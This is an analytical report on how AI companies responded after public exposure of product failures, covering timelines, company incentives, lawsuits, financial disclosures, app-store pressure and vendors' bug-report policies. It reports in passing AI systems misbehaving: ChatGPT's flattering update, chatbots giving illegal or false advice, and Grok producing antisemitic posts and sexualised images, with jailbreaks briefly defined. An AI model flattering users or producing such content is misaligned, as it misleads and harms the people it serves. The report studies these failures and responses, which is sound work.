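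Testers can't easily create a proper comparison group, because they would have to keep quiet about some dangerous products. They could more easily check whether a company had fixed the underlying fault or only the published examples, by publishing half of their questions and keeping the rest secret. If the product's answers improved only on the published half, the company had fixed only the examples.

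## What predicts a response, and how quickly

Organizations usually changed something within days of exposure, but the first change was often minor. New York City, for example, added disclaimers to its chatbot within four days but didn't switch it off for 22 months. The table shows the number of days from exposure to the first change.

| Case | Exposure | Days to first change | First change | What followed |
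|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA's Tessa | 29 May 2023 | At most 2 | Withdrawal | Still offline in 2024 |
| Air Canada's chatbot | 14 February 2024 | Unknown | Apparent withdrawal | Airline never confirmed it |
| Gemini's pictures of people | By 21 February 2024 | 1 | Withdrawal | Return announced August 2024, no second scandal |
| New York's MyCity chatbot | 29 March 2024 | At most 4 | Policy change | Errors continued, offline by February 2026 |
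| AI Overviews: rocks and glue | About 21 May 2024 | About 9 at most | Patch | Bad health answers in January 2026 |
| Character.AI and minors | October 2024 | Unclear, notices promised at once | Patch | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s after 13 months |
| Apple's news summaries | 13 December 2024 | 34 | Withdrawal | Returned September 2025 with labels |
| ChatGPT's flattery | 25 April 2025 | About 2 | Patch | Milder flattery until August 2025 |
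| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 2025 | A few | Patch | Unknown |
| Meta's chatbot rules | August 2025 | Changed before exposure | Policy change | Pause for teenagers announced after 5 months |
| ChatGPT and users in crisis | 26 August 2025 | At most 35 | Patch | Better replies, but alerts to parents still unreliable in 2026 |
| FoloToy's Kumma | 13 November 2025 | 1 | Withdrawal | On sale again after 11 days |
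| Grok's sexualised images | 28 December 2025 | 11 | Patch | Reporters still got such images in late January |
| AI Overviews: liver tests | 2 January 2026 | At most 9 | Patch | Similar searches still produced answers |
| Instagram photo tagging | 7 to 10 July 2026 | At most 3 | Withdrawal | No return mentioned |
| Google Earth's image tool | 30 July 2026 | 1 | Withdrawal | Return implied, without a date |
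| Talkie | By June 2026 | About 5 months | Withdrawal by Apple | Still on Google Play and the web |

In at least 12 of the 17 cases, the first change came within 11 days, so speed is a poor guide to how much a company was willing to change. The size of the change varied far more, even within single companies, which means company culture can't fully explain the differences.

| Company | Quick response | Slower or more limited response | Likely reason for the difference |
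|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Switched off Gemini's pictures of people | Left AI Overviews on and fixed answers | Overviews are part of Search, its main business |
| OpenAI | Restored an older model after the flattery | Added crisis protections over a year | No safe earlier version existed |
| Meta | Dropped the Instagram photo tool | Took 5 months to announce a pause in teenagers' AI characters | Meta wanted the characters to keep people on its apps |
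| xAI | Edited Grok's instructions after antisemitic posts | Restricted sexualised images in steps | The images coincided with record traffic |

### Forty campaigns against harmful algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied a similar question across a wider range of systems. They collected 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm, such as Tessa or a predictive policing system, and built a timeline of each from news articles, court papers and other public records. In 24 of them, somebody had abandoned the system by the time the study appeared in 2024.

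The researchers divide a campaign into six phases. In the discovery phase, people learn that a system exists or does harm. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence, often by testing the system, and in dissemination they spread it. Dialogue is the exchange between the system's owner and the critics. In the decision phase, the owner or a public authority chooses to repair the system, abandon it or carry on. The last phase, death, covers what remains after a shutdown. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

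Tessa's dialogue phase was short and bad-tempered. NEDA's vice president of communications accused the activist Sharon Maxwell of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. Johnson and colleagues found that owners often deny a problem, then withdraw the denial.

The death phase matters because a supplier can stay in business after losing a customer. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a system that predicts where crime will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

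By comparing systems that fell within days with others that lasted for years, Johnson and colleagues arrived at seven factors.

| Factor | Abandonment came sooner or more easily when |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected used the product themselves |
| Value proposition | Critics could see the owner's purpose and challenge it |
| Dependencies | Little else relied on the system |
| Public notice | People knew about the system early |
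| Access for testing | Outsiders could try it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press or social media spread the complaint |
| Oversight | Lawmakers were willing to ban such systems |

Most generative products do well on this list. People know they are using a chatbot, and reporters can test it. That helps explain why the first changes in these cases usually took days, whereas campaigns against systems that allocate welfare benefits often took years.

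But the list doesn't explain why Google withdrew Gemini's pictures in a day while New York kept its chatbot, since anyone could test both and both got plenty of bad press. Johnson and colleagues also warn that their phases may not describe generative AI. They chose cases with good documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, and they found the factors by reading the cases closely, not by statistical testing.

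### Ease of removal, newness and money

Google and Meta could remove Gemini's pictures of people, Instagram tagging and the Google Earth button without affecting much else. OpenAI could easily reverse the update that made its model flattering because the older model was ready to use.

Apple's summaries were harder to withdraw because Apple had to update people's phones, but that explains little of the 34 days it took.

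New York's chatbot, a stand-alone product with few users, is the clearest exception. NEDA is an exception in the other direction, since it switched off its chatbot, Tessa, just before Tessa was due to replace the charity's helpline.

AI Overviews show how hard it is to tell whether money or ease of removal matters more. Search worked for decades without the summaries, and Google still leaves them off many results pages. The feature was hard to give up more because of Google's plans for it than because of any engineering problem.

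A product's newness is a worse predictor. Gemini's pictures were three weeks old when Google paused them, and the Instagram and Google Earth tools lasted only days. But AI Overviews had been in wide release for only about a week when people shared its advice about eating rocks, and Grok's edit button was less than a week old when X Corp. began investigating. Both features stayed, while Tessa, which dated from 2018, was offline within two days. A company probably finds it easier to remove a product that few people rely on yet, but it must also want to remove it.

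Protecting revenue would explain more of the cases. Google kept AI Overviews, Meta kept the part of its image generator meant for advertisers, and Character.AI tried several milder measures before it excluded teenagers from its main product. X first restricted Grok's public image tools to paying subscribers, which could have increased its revenue.

New York's chatbot earned nothing, so commercial pressure can't explain its survival. OpenAI reversed the flattering update even though its own trial had suggested users were more likely to return every day with it. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma within about a day, although selling toys is its business. Revenue seems to predict whether a feature survives better than it predicts how quickly a company first reacts.

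Outsiders usually can't check this, because companies rarely publish what a single feature earns. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts influenced some of the decisions they studied, but they worked only from public documents.

### Who was harmed, and who could prove it

The severity of harm did not determine the response in the Instagram and Grok cases. Both involved AI images made from other people's photos on a social network, and Grok's images were far more harmful. Yet Meta withdrew its tool within three days, while X kept Grok's image tool and restricted it in steps.

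Harm to children doesn't reliably predict speed either. OpenAI cut off Kumma in a day, but Character.AI took 13 months to ban open-ended chat for minors, and Apple removed Talkie about five months after newspaper reports about children. Children's involvement does seem to affect what kind of change a company makes. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all introduced age-based restrictions and left adults' access largely unchanged.

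Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more leverage than individual users, and the cases give this mixed support. The Instagram case partly fits, because an actors' union and celebrities' representatives were among the critics. Apple's case doesn't fit, because the BBC, a large organisation, complained formally but waited more than three weeks for a reply and was offered only a label.

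Companies may also do less when they can blame somebody else. Richards and colleagues found that spokespeople replying to journalists or regulators often shifted responsibility to a third party or the user. For example, after a sepsis-detection algorithm made many more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said customers could adjust it themselves. X and xAI similarly argued that users were primarily responsible for the images they asked Grok to make.

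How easily the public can demonstrate a failure is a better predictor of how quickly a company makes its first change. Anyone could ask Gemini for a picture of a German soldier and post the result, and Android Authority (2024) reported that the pause came after about 24 hours of mounting backlash. Google Earth and the flattering version of ChatGPT were just as easy to test. Outsiders could not reproduce Apple's false alerts at will, and the most serious evidence against Character.AI and ChatGPT was in private conversations. Changes in those three cases generally took longer.

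New York's chatbot and Grok don't fit this pattern, since reporters could demonstrate both faults in minutes for as long as the faults lasted. Easy proof can also lead to a narrow fix, because a screenshot points the company to one bad answer. Google could remove the AI Overview for a particular liver-test search while similar searches still produced one.

A public complaint can also end in a private conversation. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked less well for people with darker skin, and several users complained on Twitter. According to Johnson and colleagues, Zoom didn't reply until one complaint went viral, and then it invited the man who had posted it to a call. He was convinced afterward that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised.

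### Lawsuits and money

Google, Apple and Meta made their quickest withdrawals without a court order, so legal pressure isn't necessary for a quick response. It matters more when a company wants to keep the product. X limited one of its blocks on Grok to countries where the images were illegal, and Character.AI's ban followed a warning from 44 attorneys general. New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, but the businesses that followed it faced more obvious legal danger than the city did.

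In the campaigns studied by Johnson and colleagues, every abandonment forced by a court or government agency took much longer than the voluntary ones, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. People usually sue organisations that have already refused to act, so the slowest cases end up in court, and the longer times don't show that lawsuits delay change.

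Financial filings are another way to see which failures companies take seriously. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. Language models did most of the coding, and their codes closely matched a human coder's on samples.

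Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, in 67% of incidents involving system failures, such as errors and security flaws. They did so in 2% of incidents involving social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes or the supply of news. For example, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and its parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no such risk before or after the change.

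The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates may have a legal claim, but hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate. This fits the cases above, where revenue and legal exposure were important. However, the researchers had data on disclosures but not on costs, so they can't rule out that companies omitted some expensive risks.

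Only about 1% of individual incidents led to a specific revision in the filings. When an incident involved a risk the company had not disclosed before, the company disclosed that type of risk afterwards in 9% of cases. Companies began to disclose more types of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, which suggests they were responding more to a general change in awareness than to their own failures.

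A company can also file a disclosure without fixing its product. Allmendinger and colleagues mention some product changes, including safeguards that Snap added to its chatbot, but attribute them to regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. Their sample excludes OpenAI, which isn't registered with the securities regulator and is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

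### Suppliers and app stores

For small companies, the strongest predictor of a response is whether a third party can cut off access to a model or an app store. FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models a day after the test of Kumma became public. Apple could remove Talkie from the App Store worldwide without its maker's agreement.

Apple negotiated with xAI, a larger company. It rejected updates to Grok and demanded a plan for moderating content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found in a later test that Grok's iPhone and Android apps blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photos. This is some of the best evidence that xAI's restrictions eventually worked in the apps, though the test doesn't show how much Apple contributed.

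App stores often need outsiders to find apps that break their rules. Apple and Google already had rules against "nudify" apps, which remove clothes from people in photos, but the same group found many in their stores, including 31 with age ratings suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 of the apps and Google removed seven, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

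App stores also don't always explain a removal. Chen reports in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that when Talkie first disappeared from Apple's American store, the public explanation was unspecified "technical reasons". Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell what a company must fix before its app returns.

Nobody outside Google or Apple had comparable power over AI Overviews or the iPhone's news summaries. Microsoft presumably had such power over New York City's chatbot but left it running. Having a gatekeeper therefore predicts a quick response only if the gatekeeper is willing to act.

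### Failures that companies don't accept as bugs

In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a security flaw often reports it privately, and the company fixes it before anyone publishes the details. Some companies pay for such reports. Private reporting could make public exposure less necessary, but many AI companies don't accept reports of the failures in these cases.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, eight excluded them. Of the seven that mentioned hallucination, the invention of false information, six excluded it.

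Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving the vendors in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of stolen data or models, which fit their existing idea of a security flaw.

Some of the vendors' reasons are technical. OpenAI argued that model safety problems often can't be "fixed directly", and Google said that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible. Vendors can also reasonably decline to pay a reward for every false sentence a chatbot writes.

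A company without a policy on AI flaws may still act on reports of them. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, an AI coding company, fixed AI flaws that its policy didn't mention, and that other vendors accept safety complaints through separate forms. But those forms offer no reward and often no deadline for a reply, so a user with a serious complaint about a chatbot's advice may well get a faster answer by posting a screenshot.

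### Are quick fixes exceptions or good engineering?

In *Public Platforms* (2016), Ananny and Gillespie argued that technology companies respond to public shocks by making exceptions, without changing their normal business. Their main example is Uber, whose software raises fares when demand is high. After Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in 2012, fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. Uber halted the increases after people accused it of exploiting an emergency.

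New York's attorney general later negotiated a limit on fares during emergencies, which Uber applied across the United States but not abroad. In December 2014, people fleeing the area around a hostage crisis in Sydney faced fares up to four times the normal price. Uber backed down again, offering refunds and an apology, but only after Australians had repeated the argument already made in the United States.

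Ananny and Gillespie argue that such exceptions can protect the practice people complained about. A limit during emergencies implies that the increases are acceptable the rest of the time. The company also helps write the exception, can quietly undo it later, and benefits when public anger fades after the concession. They add that presenting a service as permanently unfinished can defuse criticism. Apple and New York both presented their products this way by calling them beta versions.

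X's restrictions on Grok and Google's removal of two liver-test answers both fit this argument well. X made exceptions for certain accounts, edits and countries while keeping the image generator. Instagram's photo tool doesn't fit, because Meta dropped the whole practice. Character.AI's ban doesn't fit either, because it changed the terms for every user the company identified as a minor.

But there is a good case for restricting access before the cause is understood, because users would otherwise stay exposed while the company investigated. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats restricting access as the right first step in an emergency and cites the pause in Gemini's image generation as an example. Outside experts can then help patch the model. Afterwards the company reviews what happened without blaming individuals, so that the people who know most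 will speak honestly.

Both sides could approve of the same emergency block and disagree only about what should happen next. OpenAI came close to the full sequence after the flattering update. It applied a stopgap, rolled the update back, and then gave a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Google's response on liver tests looks more like an exception, because Google didn't say whether it had changed anything beyond the individual answers.

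Lawsuits can force a company to act, but they also make the review stage harder. The prospect of legal discovery discourages companies from writing an honest account of the failure, so they may learn less from it.

The vendors' claim that some faults can't be fixed directly supports both arguments. It explains why filters and blocked queries may be the best measures available in the first week. But a company that knows it can't remove a fault also has to decide whether to offer the feature at all, and a series of small patches lets it put off that decision.

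### Why the causes remain uncertain

All 17 cases are well known, which partly explains why the companies responded. Xiao and colleagues found public outcry in only 9% of the 1,060 incidents they studied, but nearly every case here provoked one. No company in the table clearly did nothing, although this is common in incident records. The cases can therefore suggest why some responses were faster or broader than others, but not how likely a company is to respond.

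There are also too few cases to test this many explanations. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways. The factors also overlap, since a new feature is often free, easy to remove and simple to test. All of these were true of the Google Earth tool, which Google withdrew after a day.

Changes that companies make privately distort the timing. Meta deleted its rules before publication because Reuters had asked about them, and Apple may have removed Talkie for a similar reason. Piao and colleagues point out that companies fix some technical flaws quietly, and a repair that nobody outside the company notices can't appear in the table.

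Several pressures usually act on a company at once, and some are hidden. Regulators, country blocks and bad publicity were all visible reasons for X to restrict Grok, but Apple's private threat did not become public until April 2026. The scandal had also led senators to press Apple, so it may be a mistake to look for a single cause.

It is too early to say which changes will last in the newest cases. By 5 December 2026, Instagram's photo tool had been gone for 148 days, whereas Google took 188 days to announce the return of Gemini's pictures. Google Earth's tool had been off for less time than Instagram's. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors may soon depend on a new owner. Talkie had been missing from Apple's store for less than three weeks, and it had returned in 2025 after its first removal in 2024.
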